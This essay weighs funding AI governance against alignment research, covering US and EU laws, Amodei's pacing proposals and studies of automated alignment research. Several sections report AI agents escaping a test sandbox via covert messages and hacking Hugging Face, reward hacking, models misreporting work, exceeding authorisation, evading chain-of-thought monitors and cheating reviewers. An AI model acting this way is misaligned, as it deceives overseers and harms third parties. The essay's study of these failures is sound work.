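In Dafoe's theory of impact, experts prepare for decisions that nobody can yet foresee. He bases the theory on a contrast between two ways of valuing research. Under what he calls the product model, a funder pays for the answer to a specific question, as governments did when they supported research on COVID-19 vaccines. Under the field-building model, the funder mainly pays for the expertise and contacts that researchers gain by doing the work.

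Dafoe believes in the second model but still advises most researchers to concentrate on writing good papers. He compares this to basic science, where governments award grants for the quality of the proposed research but justify the spending largely by its by-products, such as trained scientists.

A funder who accepts the product model might pay for a draft treaty and check a few years later whether anyone had used it. A funder who accepts the field-building model might pay for ten young lawyers to study AI and check a decade later where they were working. Field-building is easier to abuse, because almost anyone who runs a seminar can claim to be building expertise.

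There is at least some sign that the approach can work. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the scientific panel that advises on the European Union's AI law. He was the first executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and had worked on these questions for years before the law existed. Somebody else might have done the job equally well, so his appointment is weak evidence of counterfactual impact.

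Dafoe expected written solutions to become more valuable as particular problems grew clearer and more urgent. This has probably happened since he wrote in 2020. Legislators who want to regulate frontier models now need definite answers to questions such as how an official can tell that a new model is much more capable than the last one. A funder in late 2026 therefore has more reason to pay for finished policies than Dafoe's estimate of 80% suggests.

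### What each instrument changes

A disclosure law makes a company publish what it will do about the worst risks, so outsiders can notice if it doesn't do it. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

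New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has been able to enforce its main duties yet.

A fine of $1 million means little to a company with billions in revenue. Publication may matter more, because customers and courts can use a broken public promise against a company, but the company still writes the promise itself. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz relays a complaint from the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic was the first company to write a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy. Calvin objects that the weaker document has no binding provisions on how Anthropic uses models internally. If he is right, the law led Anthropic to write a new document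 but may not have changed its behavior.

Incident reports help officials only if companies notice the incidents and the law covers them. As signed in 2025, SB 53 counts a loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, although some kinds of deception by a model also count. An AI system could do a lot of damage to computers without meeting that definition. Europe's rules are broader, but ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes European commissioner Henna Virkkunen as saying that officials still lack an overall picture. They have learned of some cases from the press, and she said companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

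Independent audits address part of this problem, because an outsider checks whether the company does what it has promised. Illinois's frontier law, SB 315, requires them. But an auditor who depends on a company's fees may go easy on it, and one who visits once a year will see little of how the company runs its experiments. Amodei prefers evaluators who work inside the company all the time, with access like an employee's, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. These evaluators could look at the training process as well as the finished model.

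Liability raises s, the share of the damage that a company expects to pay for. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over an attack in which its agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state considers the attack entirely foreseeable because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which are much older than the current AI industry.

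California wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The state also alleges that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive, and claims like this can make a published promise cost a company money. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has ruled on these claims.

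In Hyperdimensional's *Where We Are Headed (Part II)*, the policy writer Dean Ball argues against making AI developers liable for everything their customers do. American law has long protected electricity and telecommunications companies from most claims over their customers' misuse, and he argues that no company could carry the risk for a technology the whole economy depends on. But Ball would hold a developer responsible for its own conduct. His example is an AI model that escapes during an internal test and starts scamming people online, which is not very different from what happened at OpenAI.

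Liability is less effective at deterring the largest harms. A company that can pay at most $100 billion has no more financial reason to prevent a trillion-dollar disaster than a $100 billion one, and no one could sue after human extinction. This is the best argument for letting officials stop a dangerous model before it does damage.

The European Union now has some of that power. Its AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. According to Virkkunen, providers of very capable models must, among other things, have outside experts test the models, monitor them once they are on the market, and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The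 EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with $50 billion in revenue, 3% is $1.5 billion, which is enough to change many decisions about when to release a model.

The Commission has used these powers cautiously so far. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about models that had escaped from tests. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* relays a Bloomberg report that it planned to open formal investigations of both companies in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent questions and was assessing the answers.

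Any investigation will have to deal with a gap in the AI Act, which makes exceptions for research. The models were still in testing when they attacked other organisations. Bloomberg's sources thought the Commission might treat the attacks as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

An international agreement could reduce c for companies in every country that joined, because none of them would lose business to the others by waiting. It is also the hardest instrument to enforce, because satellite images can show a missile silo but can't show whether a data centre is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. The United States and China have started with a more modest measure, a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

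### Whether voluntary promises are enough

Anthropic's record is a good test of voluntary promises because the company has made safety central to its reputation. In 2023 it promised to pause training more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. In February 2026 it rewrote its policy and dropped that pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

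The formula above predicts roughly this. Keeping the pledge required little sacrifice while Anthropic's models were too weak to trigger it, and far more once they were strong and rivals were close. A kinder explanation is that a lone pause would achieve little if other companies carried on. But that is also a reason to want a rule that binds all of them, so the episode supports the case for governance under either explanation.

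Other companies have kept their promises unevenly. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues used public disclosures to score 16 companies on the eight promises each had made to the US government. The average score was only a little above 50%. It was 17% for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. This low score may partly reflect secrecy, since a company might protect its weights well and not disclose it. Outsiders cannot tell undisclosed protection from poor protection, which is an argument for audits.

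Amodei thinks good examples spread more readily than this suggests. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", a company adopts a responsible practice and its rivals copy it to keep up. He asks new recruits who chose Anthropic because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies soon become much more interested in it. This is one chief executive's account of his own strategy. The mechanism is plausible, at least for practices that are cheap compared with losing good engineers, but holding back a profitable model costs much more.

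### Amodei's plan to slow the pace

In September 2026 Amodei called for companies to increase the capabilities of AI models more slowly. He gave two reasons: AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, known as recursive self-improvement, and the attack on Hugging Face had persuaded him that a more capable group of agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage.

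Amodei saw little sense in a pause in 2023 because nobody would have known what to do with the time. Trying to solve alignment with the models of that period, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers current models realistic enough to learn from and believes an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the danger, so he sees governance largely as a way to buy time for alignment research.

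The plan has three steps. Companies would first admit embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes it hard for competitors to coordinate. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first step.

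OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised to admit evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right" but promised nothing specific. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* adds that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. This fell well short of an agreement to slow down. The only firm promise that spread was to admit evaluators, which probably demands less of companies than any other part of the plan.

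At the end of November, Amodei followed up with five principles for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes them as follows:

1. Companies would assess a frontier model's risks when they start to train it and when they first use it internally, as well as when they release it. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
2. A government body or an approved outsider would test and audit models. Officials could halt the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
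3. Companies would have to admit independent evaluators.
4. A company with a much more capable new model would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation, and officials could extend the wait.
5. Models above a given level of capability would have to meet matching standards of safety and security, or officials could stop their training or release.

The powers over training and internal use go further than Anthropic's earlier proposals. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, proposed letting the government block the deployment of dangerous models. That power would not have helped against an attack by models that OpenAI was still testing.

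The waiting period is the most original of the five ideas. If each generation of AI helped to build the next, a 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait about six, no matter how quickly the systems could design their successors. That would limit a runaway process, though it might slow ordinary development only slightly. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which would allow 26 generations a year. During the wait, it will still use models for safety and security research if it considers them safe.

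Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 others. No law required these substantial steps. Anthropic's shares even rose 5% on the day of the announcement, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), although they had been volatile since the company went public earlier that month.

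Anthropic nevertheless released two new frontier models in November, as *Страх от загуба на контрол* points out. It chose how long to delay, and it decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough. That may be fine while its leaders are cautious and its sales are strong. The February rewrite shows how much can change when a company thinks a promise has become too burdensome.

### Objections to putting governance first

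Laws change more slowly than AI does. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and could not penalise the makers of general-purpose models until more than five years later. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that by June 2026 Amodei already considered disclosure laws like those of California and New York inadequate. New York's law had not yet taken effect at that point.

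Legislators can partly solve this by letting officials adjust the details. For example, a law could let officials extend a waiting period, or require an assessment of whatever risks a new model poses, which will stay useful longer than a list of forbidden techniques. But officials can misuse wide discretion, and they need expert staff to use it well. That need makes Dafoe's case for training people in advance look strong.

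A second worry is that rules protect the largest companies. If compliance costs $10 million a year, that is 0.02% of revenue for a company that brings in $50 billion, but 2% for one that brings in $500 million. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a race for market share is dangerous and that regulation can change the incentives. But he objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and observes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it down.

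Revenue thresholds like California's exempt small companies from the heaviest duties, and a waiting period before using a powerful new model mainly affects the companies that have one. Agreements between companies are more troubling, because firms that jointly decide how fast to improve their products are behaving like a cartel, even if their motives are good. A law is therefore a safer way to set the pace than a private deal, since it involves officials who answer to voters.

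Regulation could also keep useful tools from patients. The same general-purpose model may help one person plan a cyberattack and another treat a child. Penda's clinics ran their advice tool on GPT-4o, so they would have lost the model too if a regulator had withdrawn it because of hackers. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader version of this objection in AI Snake Oil's *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, and argue that if they are right, drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse. They would rather reduce uncertainty about AI and make society more resilient to its failures.

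This objection is more serious for some instruments than for others. Reporting and audits would hardly delay a clinic, and they help reduce the uncertainty that concerns Narayanan and Kapoor. Amodei's waiting period restricts how a company uses a new model to build the next one, so doctors could use the new model in the meantime. Penda's second trial took over a year from its first patient to its published results, so 90 days seems fairly short by comparison. A power to block models altogether could do much more harm to patients, especially if officials withdrew a model that clinics already depended on.

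The most damaging objection may be that nobody has shown that these laws work. A trial like Penda's is impossible for SB 53, because companies generally offer the same models in California and Texas, so a state law that changes their behaviour probably changes it everywhere. Researchers could compare companies before and after the law, but the public alarm of 2026 would have changed their behaviour anyway. Wang and her colleagues measured how far companies had kept their promises, but did not test whether keeping them prevented any harm.

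Supporters of governance can reasonably reply that most of the laws are new and that a prevented catastrophe leaves no trace. But a donor can't treat a lack of evidence as a sign of success, and some effects are measurable. Researchers could count the incidents that companies report and compare them with those that victims, journalists or former employees reveal later. If European officials are still learning about many cases from newspapers in two years, the reporting rules will have failed at a fairly simple task.

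## The case for alignment research first

People who put alignment research first argue that medical deployment and governance both depend on it, and will depend on it more as AI systems take over more of the work. A law can require a company to make its AI system safe, but the company can't comply if nobody knows how. Officials could ban the system instead, but patients would then lose whatever benefits it might have brought.

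Penda's tool only shows clinical officers coloured warnings, which they can ignore. A more capable system might order tests, prescribe drugs and write up the results for thousands of patients a day. If it sometimes hid its mistakes, the clinic's records would look fine, and so would any trial that relied on them.

Developers train models in a way that makes this kind of fault likely. In reinforcement learning, software scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The score is a stand-in for what the developers want. If a model gets full marks whenever a program passes its tests, it can score just as well by rewriting the tests as by fixing the program. Researchers call this reward hacking, and more training can make it worse. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, has studied the problem with OpenAI. Its *A Pilot Towards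 Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that in this work, models increasingly favoured a grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning went on.

The most serious version of the argument is that a failure might be irreversible. Engineers made aircraft safe largely by studying crashes, which works as long as people survive the failure and control the next attempt. A very capable AI system might prevent people from correcting their mistakes. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's description of one way this could happen in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A model that helps with AI research could alter test results or supply bad training data, and its work might look ordinary. The faults would then pass into later models, including any that researchers used to look for faults.

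This argument fails if AI systems never become capable enough to resist correction, or if people always notice the faults in time. Nobody can test either claim on systems that don't exist yet. But plenty of evidence now shows that ordinary training leaves serious faults that already limit what people can do with AI.

### What misaligned models have already cost

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a July test of how well several models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI had tried to keep the models off the internet, but the agents found a way to leave each other messages, got online, and broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers to the test. The test had 898 tasks, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages.

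The agents attacked another company without being told to. Most of them had already found the right answer to their task by cheating, but they carried on because they expected the grader to check how they had got it. The grader didn't check this, so the attack didn't raise their scores.

Better security could also have prevented this. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual safeguards for the test, and one of its teams had seen some of the warning signs in late May. The incident shows that agents can cause serious harm in pursuit of a goal that nobody gave them. OpenAI was still able to stop them once it understood what they were doing, so the incident isn't evidence that people have lost the ability to correct AI systems. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into other organisations' systems, admitted that it had seen no warning of misalignment this severe in its audits before release.

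In September OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. The model was better than its predecessor at complex tasks, so these faults kept a more useful product from the public.

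The loss was fairly small, however. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so users waited about two to seven weeks longer than planned. It also isn't clear that the wait solved the problem. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work.

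Future losses could be larger. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that their unreleased models were better at mathematics, science and AI research than any released system, but harder to control. Some of these models may never reach the public. AI company employees have an interest in making their products sound powerful, so this claim calls for some caution. If it is true, though, medical researchers may soon have to wait for alignment work before using the best models.

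### From a finding to a usable method

Alignment research has to pass through several stages before it makes anyone safer, starting with a finding about how a model goes wrong. After the July attack, for example, OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that attempts to search for hidden files and evaluation code had become more common during one training run. The training had then reinforced this behaviour.

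A finding is only useful if someone can turn it into a test or a way of training models. The July agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible, so an obvious step is to test whether a model will admit that it can't complete a task. Anthropic has added such a test, a hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

A 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, tested a way to train models not to scheme, meaning not to secretly pursue goals that their developers did not intend. Because secret goals are hard to observe, the researchers counted covert actions, such as breaking a rule without admitting it or deliberately doing badly on a test. They trained models to reason about written rules against such behaviour before acting, then ran 26 evaluations that differed greatly from the training. In OpenAI's model o3, the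 rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

That is a reduction of about 97%, which suggests that alignment research can reduce the problem. But a system that performed a million tasks a day would still take 4,000 covert actions a day if it behaved as it did in the tests. Real tasks probably provoke bad behaviour less often than tests designed to provoke it, so the true number might be much lower.

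### Why cost decides adoption

Even an effective alignment method does nothing if developers don't use it. The drawbacks of using one, which researchers call the alignment tax, include extra computing, delay, and any loss in the model's usefulness.

In the previous section's example, the company released its model at once because a three-month delay would have cost it $200 million and saved it only $100 million. Alignment research can change that decision by making safety cheaper. If researchers found a way to reduce the risk by the same amount with a three-week delay, the cost would fall to about $46 million, and the company would choose to wait even if no law required it.

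Lost usefulness is harder to measure than delay. An agent that asks permission at every step will rarely exceed its authority, but it saves its user little work. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the withheld model had become less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is finished, but worse at staying within its limits. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to get the balance right. A method that made an agent ask only before risky steps would be much easier to sell than one that made it ask all the time.

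Safety incidents have already delayed OpenAI's training. After the July incident, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks and held back some larger training runs for longer. In September another agent got past its network restrictions, and OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI now wants stronger evidence of alignment throughout training, and accepts that this will slow its releases.

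Rivals don't always slow down together. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its August pause only days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough to carry on. An alignment method can still spread among rivals if they lose little by using it.

### Whether good behaviour lasts outside the laboratory

A method also has to work in real use. In the 2025 anti-scheming study, the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested, and the researchers found evidence that this belief made covert actions less common. Some of the fall from 13% to 0.4% may therefore have come from models recognising the tests, in which case the training would help less in real use.

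More recent evidence suggests that models can behave either better or worse in practice than in tests, so researchers can't just assume they behave somewhat worse. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study of six models by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI. They compared a test of whether models respect warnings with similar situations in anonymised records of real programming work. All six models did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points.

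The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain part of this gap. Their written reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it guessed instead that it was supposed to resist malicious instructions planted in its material, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, probably because a model that takes a warning for a trick will ignore it. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases to real ones only roughly, and that six models are a small sample.

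OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes how the company supplements fixed tests by monitoring models during training and use and by running adversarial audits. Infobae reports that in these audits, AI agents with a lot of computing power search for faults in a model. The agents have caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating records.

These approaches have weaknesses too. Monitoring relies heavily on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. In the system card that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI concedes that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests, and shows more signs of recognising evaluations. OpenAI had earlier written, in a passage quoted by the newsletter Transformer, that if GPT-6 Astra covertly did badly on purpose, "we would likely be unable to catch it." OpenAI therefore regards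 the model's underlying alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an extra layer. The weakness of monitoring is an argument for alignment research, but it also means that nobody can be sure how well the research is working.

A method tested on one agent may also fail when many agents work together, as they did in July. Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced solutions that were more effective but less aligned than those of individual agents.

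Finally, the method has to lower the risk for the world as a whole, and that depends on how many developers use it. Suppose, for illustration, that four companies each have an independent 4% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 15%. If three companies adopt a method that cuts their own risk to 1%, the total falls to about 7%, and the fourth company accounts for more than half of what remains. A method that every company can afford may therefore do more good than a better one that only the richest or most careful will use.

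### What automated researchers achieved

An Anthropic study from August 2026 is the best evidence so far that some alignment problems are fairly easy to reduce. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could find ways to correct ten known faults, including deception, reward hacking, and sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong).

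For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, and tried it on a small open model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the result, and the agents used the score to decide what to try next. They could not copy behaviour from a stronger model or train on the test questions.

Each fault had three to five benchmarks, which are standard tests with a numerical score. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

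closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

Here the baseline is the model's score before training and the optimum is a perfect score, so a model that starts at 40% and reaches 70% has closed half the gap. The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which penalizes uneven results. A method that closed 80% of the gap on one benchmark and none on another would score zero overall, compared with 40% under an ordinary average. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. This puts a rough limit on the alignment tax, though a method could still damage abilities that nobody tested.

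The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Variety in the benchmarks seems to have been important, because agents that trained against a single benchmark got results that did not carry over to others.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with people. They asked 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each on a method. The researchers produced 30 ideas for seven of the ten faults, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%. For three of the faults, no human idea both improved safety and passed the check on the model's general abilities.

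This comparison puts the humans at a disadvantage. They had one attempt and could not revise their idea after seeing a score. A person who saw that her method had made a model worse at mathematics could probably have fixed the method. The agents tried roughly 150 methods, and the researchers compared the best of these with the best human idea. Because the scores were noisy, choosing the highest also exaggerates how well the agents did. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison, and they note that researchers at the leading AI companies might have done better.

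Still, the agents are useful because they can try 150 methods cheaply. Each cost about $4 an hour to run, so five of them cost about $960 for 48 hours, not counting the computers that trained the models. One human researcher cost $1,200 for eight hours.

A smaller experiment came closer to how companies might use such agents. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, before it had received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, using only about 2,400 training examples, the agent brought the model's score in an audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But the audit covered only the ten faults the agent was trying to fix, while Anthropic's full training has to deal with many others.

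### Whether companies would do the work anyway

Customers don't want an agent that lies about what it has done, so AI companies have a commercial reason to fix that. They seem to be making progress. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that in one of OpenAI's internal tests of computer use, GPT-5.6 Sol produced misaligned outcomes 18.8% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 3.4%. A donor who pays for work that OpenAI would have done anyway has little impact.

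Companies have less commercial incentive to fix faults that customers never see. The main model behind the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so no customer could have complained about it. Customers are also unlikely to notice a fault that appears once in ten million tasks, or one that harms somebody else. A donor could therefore do more good by funding work on rare or hidden faults than by helping companies make their agents more polite.

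More independent testing is also needed, because companies have an interest in getting good results from their own tests. Six people from Apollo Research are to spend four months inside OpenAI looking for signs that its models undermine attempts to control them. OpenAI has agreed to let them publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. The pilot covers only one company, but it is an early trial of the embedded evaluators that Amodei wants.

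### Safety research that makes AI more capable

Some alignment research also speeds up the development of more powerful AI. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, grew partly out of safety research and then helped turn language models into popular commercial chatbots.

Anthropic's automated researchers have the same potential. TechCrunch's *An Anthropic researcher just gave us a peek at self-improving AI* (2026) presented them as an early look at AI systems that train other AI systems. Chen and colleagues have published their code, so somebody could presumably replace the safety benchmarks with programming ones and have the agents try to make a model more capable.

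Such research does more good than harm if it speeds up safety work more than it speeds up the arrival of dangerous systems. Suppose dangerous systems are four years away and the safety work they require will take five, leaving a gap of 12 months. A project that saves six months of safety work and brings dangerous systems two months closer reduces the gap to eight months. If it brought them eight months closer, the gap would grow to 14 months, and the project would make the world less safe.

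Most projects are hard to assess in this way, but some guesses are reasonable. A better test for deception probably does little to make models more powerful. A method that helps agents finish long tasks as instructed could make them both safer and much more useful, so companies would adopt it quickly and build on it. A low alignment tax helps a method spread, but the method can then also speed up the AI race. A funder can reduce this risk by favouring research on detecting faults. Rejecting every method with commercial value would be a mistake, though, because developers may ignore methods that have none.

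### Obedience to the wrong people

An aligned system can still do terrible things if its user wants it to. Developers can train models to refuse some requests, and OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra is much harder than its predecessors to trick into helping with harmful ones. But refusal training does not settle who decides what a model should refuse. The developer can usually change what the model refuses, and so can anyone who steals and retrains it.

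Perfect obedience might even remove a protection that people have now. A general who wants to overthrow a government needs thousands of soldiers to cooperate, and some of them will refuse. If he had an army of perfectly obedient AI systems instead, none of them would refuse.

Supporters of alignment research can reply that good intentions are no use either if AI systems don't carry them out. This is true, and it is strongest as a reply to the idea that governance alone would be enough. But needing both doesn't settle which should come first. If alignment succeeds and governance fails, a small group could end up with enormous power.

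### Whether AI will do the research itself

Paying for more human researchers may seem wasteful if AI agents can already improve on experienced researchers' first ideas for $4 an hour. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and some other faults with little human help. Anthropic also reports that its agents outperformed human researchers on the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it.

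These successes come from problems where a computer can score the answer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that important parts of alignment research can't be scored this way. An example might be deciding whether a large and contradictory set of results shows that a new model is safe. AI agents doing this research could make systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, even if they aren't trying to sabotage the work. Developers would then be confident that they had aligned the next model when they hadn't.

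Agents could also sabotage the research or cheat. Chen and colleagues caught their agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In about two thirds of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same model to try for a luckier score. Other agents disguised a forbidden plan to get it past a reviewer. None of the 39 attempts produced a method that the researchers reported, but the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection. More capable agents that pursued high scores more strongly might be much harder to catch.

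Human researchers are therefore still worth funding, but for somewhat different work. Paying people to invent training methods for faults that already have good benchmarks makes less sense than it did a year ago. In another part of Anthropic's study, agents that started from human ideas did no better than agents that chose their own direction. But the agents had nothing to work on until people had identified a fault and built a way to measure it. One of OpenAI's teams saw agents using their improvised message board in late May, yet the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not realise what was going on. More people who can recognise new kinds of fault, or turn them into tests, would be valuable.

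The agents also relied on published research. In 98% of their attempts to reduce sycophancy, they used a form of training that built on a 2023 method. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review in a single test run, the share of the gap the agents closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. One run is weak evidence, but it suggests that agents will do worse on problems that few people have studied.

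Checking the agents' work will also take time. Each of the 1,601 attempts in Anthropic's study came with a short paper explaining the method. At two hours per paper, one person would need well over a year to read them all. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring companies to document why a frontier training run is safe before they continue it. If AI systems write most of that documentation, somebody will need enough expertise to find the mistakes.

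A funder should also consider how soon the money will have an effect. Funding a five-year doctorate is risky if AI agents may do most routine alignment research before the student finishes. A grant that lets an experienced researcher start checking automated work next month looks better. But if the hardest parts can't be automated for a decade, the field will badly need people who are only now starting their training.

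## Views that combine the three

Most people who fear that AI could cause human extinction work on alignment or governance, but Andrew Critch spends most of his time on a health care start-up. He is a mathematician who has worked on the control of AI since 2012. *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (Critch, 2024) explains his choice. He thinks companies like his could help humanity survive AI.

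Others argue that the same work can serve two or even all three priorities. These arguments are attractive because they seem to spare donors from choosing.

### Critch's case for health care

In 2024 Critch estimated that humanity had about a 15% chance of surviving the development of AI. He saw a 35% chance that people would lose control of one of the first systems with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most tasks, and go extinct as a result. He expected most of that danger to come before 2030. He saw a further 50% chance that people would keep control at first, then gradually hand the economy over to machines and die out by 2050 from pollution, lack of resources or war.

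The 50% covers only futures without the early loss of control. Those futures have a total probability of 65%, so he expected extinction in about 77% of them (50 divided by 65). On his figures, even if research made AI systems perfectly obedient, humanity would have less than a one-in-four chance of surviving. The figures are personal guesses.

The slower danger depends on a division in the economy. Mines, builders, power companies and factories can serve machines as well as people, while hospitals, farms, schools and entertainers serve only people. Once AI can do all the work, the first group could keep growing without human workers or customers while the second shrank.

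Some people would have to allow this. Critch expects 1% to 10% of humanity to tolerate it, either because they care more about their own goals or because they think machines should replace us. He calls this attitude "successionism". Based on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, he guesses that as many as 10% of AI developers share it. Alignment research would not stop them, because their AI systems would be doing what they wanted.

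Critch proposes strengthening the industries that serve people. A profitable health company has a commercial interest in keeping its customers alive, so it might lobby for laws that require human involvement in industry. Critch also wants these industries to benefit enough from AI over about five years that people can keep pace with machines.

He prefers health care to farming or education for three reasons. It gives people more years of healthy life whatever happens later. It also forces developers to work out how an AI system should care for someone while respecting their autonomy and informed consent, which he considers a central problem of alignment. Finally, it is unlikely to alarm a rival country. The Chinese government would probably not worry much about better American hospitals, but it might see better American education or entertainment as propaganda.

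Critch's company offers a more modest service. He told a reader that it collects a patient's medical records, researches a health question, and helps the patient prepare for a doctor's appointment.

Critch thinks loss of control is the more immediate danger, and he spends 1 to 1.5 days a week on it. He gives several reasons for not working mainly with AI companies or governments. Many more people work on loss of control than when he started, and he believes he is unusually good at foreseeing problems five or more years away. He also wants more idealistic people to start businesses, because industry drives so much of what happens. Finally, he would find it rewarding to help patients even if humanity did not survive.

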